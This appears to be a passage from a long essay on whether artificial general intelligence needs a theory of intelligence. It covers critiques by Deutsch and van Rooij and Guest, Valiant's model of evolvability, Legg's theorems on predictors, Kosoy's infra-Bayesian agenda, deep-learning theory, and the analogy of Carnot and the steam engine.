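On performance, they predicted that any AI of the next few decades would be wrong in exponentially many situations. This is a much weaker criticism than it sounds. Situations 1,000 bits long number 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, so a system that was wrong in only one in a billion of them would still be wrong in about 10²⁹². People surely make mistakes in exponentially many situations too. The prediction could therefore be true of a system that was better than any human at everything, so no list of achievements could refute it.

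If "decoy" means that a system's ability is only apparent, the record refutes the label for some tasks. A proof that passes a checker is a proof, whatever produced it, and a repaired kernel no longer has the flaw. The label is more reasonable for a chatbot that sounds like a sympathetic friend, because users may have little besides appearance to judge it by.

Van Rooij and Guest's claim about explanation still holds. They accuse AI research of habitually mistaking its artifacts for theories of cognition, or even for minds. They don't want psychology to avoid AI altogether, and recommend studying the scope and limits of computational models. A machine that proves theorems isn't a theory of how mathematicians think, just as an aeroplane isn't a theory of how birds fly. If a system solves problems no human could solve, that is even some evidence that it works differently from a human mind. But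 AGI as an engineering goal doesn't require a theory of human thought, so the claim doesn't cast doubt on whether engineers can build it.

### Where the two sides disagree

Some of these disputes are about facts that researchers can measure, such as how often a system fails on unfamiliar tasks, how well it judges its own reliability, and whether it gets better at a job over several months. They could give a newly hired person and a model with notes the same unfamiliar work for half a year, and have people grade the results without knowing which are the model's.

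If the model did as well as the person, anyone who doubts current systems because they don't retain what they learn should change their mind. Maudlin would still want to know how the model did it, and van Rooij and Guest would still deny that it explained anything about people. If the model did badly, Chen and colleagues could still call it generally intelligent, since they judge the skills a system has and set aside how efficiently it acquires them. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran doubts their starting assumption that Turing would have credited humans with general intelligence, because the universality Turing described was a property of computers.

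If we accept Chen and colleagues' target, existing systems already show that artificial general intelligence can be built. The companies that trained them have records of the algorithm, the data and the amount of computation, which in some cases may be below 10²⁶ operations. These systems are very capable, but they haven't yet met a target that includes learning a new job and remembering it.

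## Why there is no theory of human-like intelligence

AI companies know exactly how they trained their models, but no theory lets anyone predict from the training method what a model will be able to do. One possible reason is that evolution produced minds without using a theory, so studying minds may not reveal one. Minds may also be too complicated for a short theory. Or researchers may lack a central idea, or have the right ideas but unfinished mathematics. More than one of these explanations could be true.

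### Evolution worked without a theory

Natural selection keeps whatever works, so it can produce an eye without any knowledge of optics. It can likewise produce a mind even if nobody has ever described why that mind works. But this doesn't explain why scientists still haven't found the principles behind the mind, since hearts also evolved and physiologists understand them well.

Selection also can't produce just anything in the time available. Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, proposed a theory of what it can produce. In his model, an organism faces n conditions that are each on or off, such as whether a cell is making a particular protein. For every combination x of these conditions there is an ideal response f(x), and the organism's own rule gives the response r(x). Both are either +1 or −1. The rule's performance is

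Perf(r) = Σ f(x) × r(x) × D(x), summed over all combinations x,

where D(x) is how often x occurs. A perfect rule scores 1 and random responses score 0 on average.

A class of ideal responses is evolvable if mutation and selection can get within ε of a perfect score from any starting rule. The numbers of generations, mutants per generation and experiences used to test each mutant must all be polynomial in n and 1/ε. Improvements therefore have to be large enough to detect in a moderate number of experiences.

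Valiant proved that evolution can find rules like "respond only if conditions 1 and 4 both hold" when all combinations of conditions are equally common. Mutations add a condition to the rule, remove one or swap one for another. Adding a condition that belongs in the rule usually improves the score enough for selection to favor it, so the number of generations grows only as n log(n/ε). But the proof allows about (n/ε)⁶ experiences for testing each mutant, which is 10¹⁸ for 100 conditions and an ε of 0.1, ignoring constant factors.

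Evolution in this model can't find parity rules, such as "respond if an odd number of the conditions in a certain set hold". An organism that has the set wrong by a single condition responds correctly exactly half the time, the same as if it had the set completely wrong, so selection has no small improvements to build on. A learner that can examine individual examples finds the set easily, which makes evolution strictly weaker than learning. Feldman and Valiant warn against looking for "some mystical extra power in evolution".

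Valiant suggests that complex mechanisms evolve in stages. Rules that evolved earlier provide new conditions for later rules to use, and complexity can build up without limit as long as each layer is useful by itself. To prove that evolution could produce a human mind this way, someone would have to list the stages and show that each was beneficial and evolvable in the environment of its time, but nobody has such a list.

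The proof would also have to cover situations that the organism's ancestors never met, which Valiant's measure of performance leaves out. Our ancestors were selected for tasks like gathering berries and escaping lions, yet humans can write software and design rockets. The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy gives this example in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) and takes it as a hint that some general guarantee of performance underlies intelligence. If so, a theory could aim to identify that guarantee.

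### Could the brain be its own shortest description?

According to von Neumann's *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, McCulloch and Pitts showed that a finite network of simple artificial neurons can carry out any behaviour that someone can describe completely and unambiguously in words. Anyone who could fully describe human intelligence could therefore design a network that had it, though the network might be too big to build.

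Von Neumann doubted that the description would be manageable. A triangle with straight sides is easy to define, but people also recognise triangles with curved or incomplete sides, and triangles that consist only of shading. Each addition makes the definition longer and its boundaries vaguer. Triangles are also a tiny part of what he called visual analogy, the ability to see that different shapes are alike. He thought the simplest way to define visual analogy might be to describe the connections in the brain's visual system. He still wanted a new logical theory of complicated machines, but expected logic to become more like neurology in the process.

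Image recognition has so far turned out much as von Neumann feared. Nobody has written a definition of a cat that works as well as a trained network with millions of weights.

However, short instructions can produce something that takes far more information to describe. The human genome has about three billion letters of two bits each, or 750 megabytes. A list of which neurons connect at each of 10¹⁴ synapses would take at least 450 terabytes, so the genome can't contain a wiring diagram of an adult brain. It has to specify a way of growing and learning instead. The genome isn't enough by itself, since it needs a cell to read it and a child needs experience to learn from. But a theory of how a mind develops could be far shorter than a description of the finished mind, just as a language model's training code is tiny compared with its weights.

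### Legg's theorem about powerful predictors

A theorem from 2006 seems to support von Neumann. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg considers endless sequences of 0s and 1s that some program can generate. A predictor is a program that always gives a guess for the next digit. It learns a sequence if, from some point on, it makes no mistakes. Legg allows it unlimited data, time and memory, and defines complexity as the length of the shortest program.

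Legg proved that any predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n bits must itself have a complexity of about n bits or more. For any predictor, a programmer can write a slightly longer program that runs the predictor and always outputs the opposite of the digit it predicts, so the predictor is wrong every time. Every predictor therefore fails on some sequence that is about as complex as itself. Solomonoff's method avoids this limit only because no computer can run it.

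Legg also proved that, beyond some value of n, nobody can prove that any particular predictor learns all sequences of complexity up to n, although such predictors exist. Suppose someone could prove it for n = 1,000,000. A program could then search through all possible proofs until it found one of this kind, and output the predictor. That program needs only the rules of logic and the number 1,000,000, so it might be a thousand bits long. But the predictor's complexity has to be about a million bits, so a program that short can't output it, which is a contradiction. Legg estimates that the limit is around n = 1,000 for reasonable choices of logic and reference machine.

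Legg concludes that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. AI research has become mainly experimental, but probably not because of these theorems. The sequences that only complex predictors can learn are practically impossible to compute. Legg describes a simple predictor that eventually learns every sequence whose first n digits take fewer than 2ⁿ steps to generate for all large enough n. For the first hundred digits, this limit is about 10³⁰ steps, so the predictor can learn any sequence that people could realistically produce. It is far too slow to use, but it is simple and Legg could prove that it works.

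The trick of outputting the opposite digit also works against fast predictors, because reversing a digit takes almost no time, so no fast predictor can learn every sequence that is about equally fast to generate. People can't do this either. If a machine could simulate you and always do the opposite of what you predicted, you would never learn to predict it, but you would still be generally intelligent. A proof that a simple algorithm is enough for human-level intelligence doesn't have to include such sequences in its tasks, so Legg's theorems don't rule it out.

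### Deutsch's missing idea

David Deutsch thinks the gap is philosophical. The introduction to his *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) summarises his view, taken from the philosopher Karl Popper, that scientific theories are "bold conjectures" which people test against evidence but don't derive from it. On this view, an AGI must be able to invent new explanations, and nobody knows how people do that.

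In a passage quoted in a discussion of his essay *Creative blocks*, Deutsch claims that programmers can't specify the ability to discover new theories the way they specify everything else programs do. They can say in advance what a temperature converter should output, but to do the same for a program that discovers new theories, they would already need to have the theories.

Deutsch has drawn strong conclusions from this. *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* quotes him as saying that the field had made no progress in six decades. A reader replies that methods for reasoning with probabilities were an important advance. In a talk summarized in Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and AI*, Deutsch said that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. More recently, according to The Decoder's *true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he argued that nobody can test for AGI as they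 would test software, because human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations".

A commenter on *Creative blocks* objects that creativity must be some form of search, which experience makes more efficient. Recent results fit this view fairly well. Besides the new mathematical proofs, Genewein and colleagues mention faster ways to multiply matrices and "tournaments" in which AI agents propose competing hypotheses about new uses for existing drugs. Making guesses and eliminating the bad ones is close to what Deutsch says scientists do. He could reply that people chose the problems, but leaving that choice to people is a much smaller gap than having no idea how to create explanations.

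Evolution is also a difficulty for Deutsch's view, summarised in io9's *Will philosophy unlock the puzzle that is artificial intelligence?*, that AI needs a major breakthrough in our understanding of how human thinking works. Evolution produced creative people without any theory of how they think. A programmer writing the algorithm by hand would need the missing explanation, but a training method that searches for the algorithm might not. Engineers might therefore not need a theory of creativity first, even if Deutsch is right that nobody has one.

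### Theories of ideal agents

Kosoy is more optimistic about mathematics. In her learning-theoretic agenda, she aims for a general theory of intelligent agents, partly so that researchers can prove whether an AI design will pursue the goals its designers intended. She starts from AIXI and tries to replace its unrealistic assumptions, beginning with unlimited computation.

Fast algorithms with guarantees exist for environments that have few states and no irreversible actions. If some actions are irreversible, approximating the best policy is NP-hard, even when the agent has only a few simple hypotheses. Realistic environments also have far too many states for these algorithms. A hundred objects with ten possible states each have 10¹⁰⁰ combined states. Kosoy therefore wants a language that describes an environment in terms of its parts, so that the computation needed for planning grows with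 the length of the description instead of the number of states.

Most guarantees also assume that one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly true, but an agent much smaller than the world can't hold an exact model of it. Kosoy and Alexander Appel's solution, infra-Bayesianism, allows hypotheses that describe only some aspects of the world. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) includes the example of a robot that knows the probabilities of how objects will move but has only a range of possibilities for what people will do. The agent chooses the action with the best guaranteed result. Suppose that going down a crowded corridor earns the robot a reward of 1 if people step aside and 0.2 if they don't, while a longer route always earns 0.6. If the robot has no basis for estimating how likely people are to step aside, it takes the longer route.

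Appel and Kosoy proved bounds on how much less reward such an agent gets while learning than it could have guaranteed itself if it had known which hypothesis was true. For environments with a limited number of states, their bound on the total loss over T episodes grows roughly as √T, while the best previous bound grew as T^(2/3). To reduce the average loss per episode to a tenth, the agent needs about 100 times as many episodes under the new bound and 1,000 times as many under the old one. But their algorithm needs too much computation to be practical, and they leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can do as well.

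*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the first working agent of this kind. In the worst case, it lost less than standard agents. But it handles only problems in which the agent's choices don't change the situation it faces next, so it is still very far from being able to run a household robot.

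Kosoy wrote in 2023 that most of the work was still to come. One reason is that very few people are doing it. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated funding request by Kosoy, describes a team of two that had spent about $400,000 over the preceding year and wanted to hire a third researcher. More researchers would help, but they would still have to find out which properties of the real world make planning easier than in the worst case.

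### Theories of deep learning

A much larger group of researchers studies how neural networks learn. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that this work is turning into a science, which they call learning mechanics. It would predict how training proceeds, much as physics predicts how objects move. Researchers can record every weight at every step, but training is still hard to predict because billions of weights interact with one another and with complicated data.

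Theorists can solve some simplified cases exactly. If they remove the nonlinear parts of a network, they can often calculate the order in which it learns patterns in the data, from strongest to weakest. They can also solve infinitely wide networks. With the usual starting weights, each weight barely changes during training, so the problem reduces to a kind of linear regression. The solution can accurately predict the network's error on new examples. But unlike real networks, this network never develops new internal features, so the theory often overestimates how much data real networks need. If theorists scale down the output more strongly, an infinitely wide network does learn features, but it is harder to analyse.

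Theory has also partly explained a pattern in the training of real networks. The loss is like a landscape in which training moves downhill, and its sharpness is how steeply the sides of the valley curve. When the computer uses all the data at each step, sharpness usually rises to about 2/η and stays there, where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. In a simple valley with sharpness λ, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by

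1 − ηλ.

If η is 0.1, then 2/η is 20. With a sharpness of 15, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by −0.5, so training overshoots but ends up closer. With a sharpness of 25, the factor is −1.5, and each step ends further away. In real networks the valleys are less regular, and theorists have shown how the overshooting pushes the weights towards flatter ground. They can't yet predict how sharpness first rises in realistic networks.

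The lack of an explanation for scaling laws is an even bigger gap. Simon and colleagues say that nobody knows why loss falls as a power law or what determines the exponents. The explanation may lie in the structure of the data, but the network's design and the training method may matter too. Until this is known, developers have to measure exponents like Chinchilla's α and β.

The theory has had some practical successes, such as a method for choosing training settings on a small network and transferring them to a large one. Still, Simon and colleagues admit that theory plays little role in everyday practice.

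Unfinished mathematics seems to be the best explanation for the missing theory, since researchers can name the specific results they lack. Kosoy's programme has guarantees about reward but no algorithm efficient enough for realistic environments. Learning mechanics covers algorithms that are efficient enough to run, but it mostly predicts loss and other averages instead of success at tasks. Even if both programmes reached their goals, researchers would still need a mathematical description of human tasks, which might be very long if von Neumann was right.

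### Steam engines came before thermodynamics

Engineers may be able to build AGI without any of this. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of a mine by 1712, and it was another 112 years before the French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out what limits such engines. Carnot showed that the best possible efficiency depends only on the temperatures between which the engine works. In its modern form, his result is

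maximum efficiency = 1 − T_cold/T_hot,

with temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine that uses steam at 100°C and releases heat at 20°C can turn at most 21 per cent of its heat into work. At 600°C the limit is 66 per cent.

Carnot's theory showed designers that no mechanism could exceed the limit on an engine's efficiency, and that higher temperatures could raise that limit. Rudolf Diesel started from this theory when he designed his engine in the 1890s, and by 1897 the engine turned about 26 per cent of the fuel's energy into work. Simon and colleagues hope that a theory of deep learning will be similarly useful and that, like thermodynamics, it will explain more than the machines that inspired it.

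But thermodynamics doesn't contain a design for an engine, and Genewein and colleagues compare the theory of AIXI to it in this respect. Even a very good theory of intelligence might set limits and suggest directions while leaving most of the engineering to experiment.

### What builders can't know in advance

If a system built without a theory fails its tests, its builders may not be able to tell whether the method is wrong or just needs more data and computation. A proof that the method is sufficient at a certain scale, or that it fails at every scale, would settle this.

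AI developers also can't know how much more efficient their algorithms could become. Before Carnot, an engineer whose engine turned 3 per cent of its heat into work had no way to tell whether 6 per cent was possible. AI developers have made their algorithms several times as efficient each year, but they can't predict when the gains will run out.

The most serious gap is in predicting how a system will behave in situations unlike its tests. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* argues that experiments alone give little confidence about new domains, larger scales or different algorithms. A theory can help even without producing exact numbers, because it shows which differences between the tests and the real world are likely to matter. Such guidance is especially important when mistakes can't be undone, since builders then can't rely on trial and error.

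The assumptions behind a proof about a system have to be explicit, so people would at least know what to check, but the proof wouldn't remove all doubt. Kosoy compares it to a provably secure way of sending messages, which doesn't protect someone who uses their birthday as a password.
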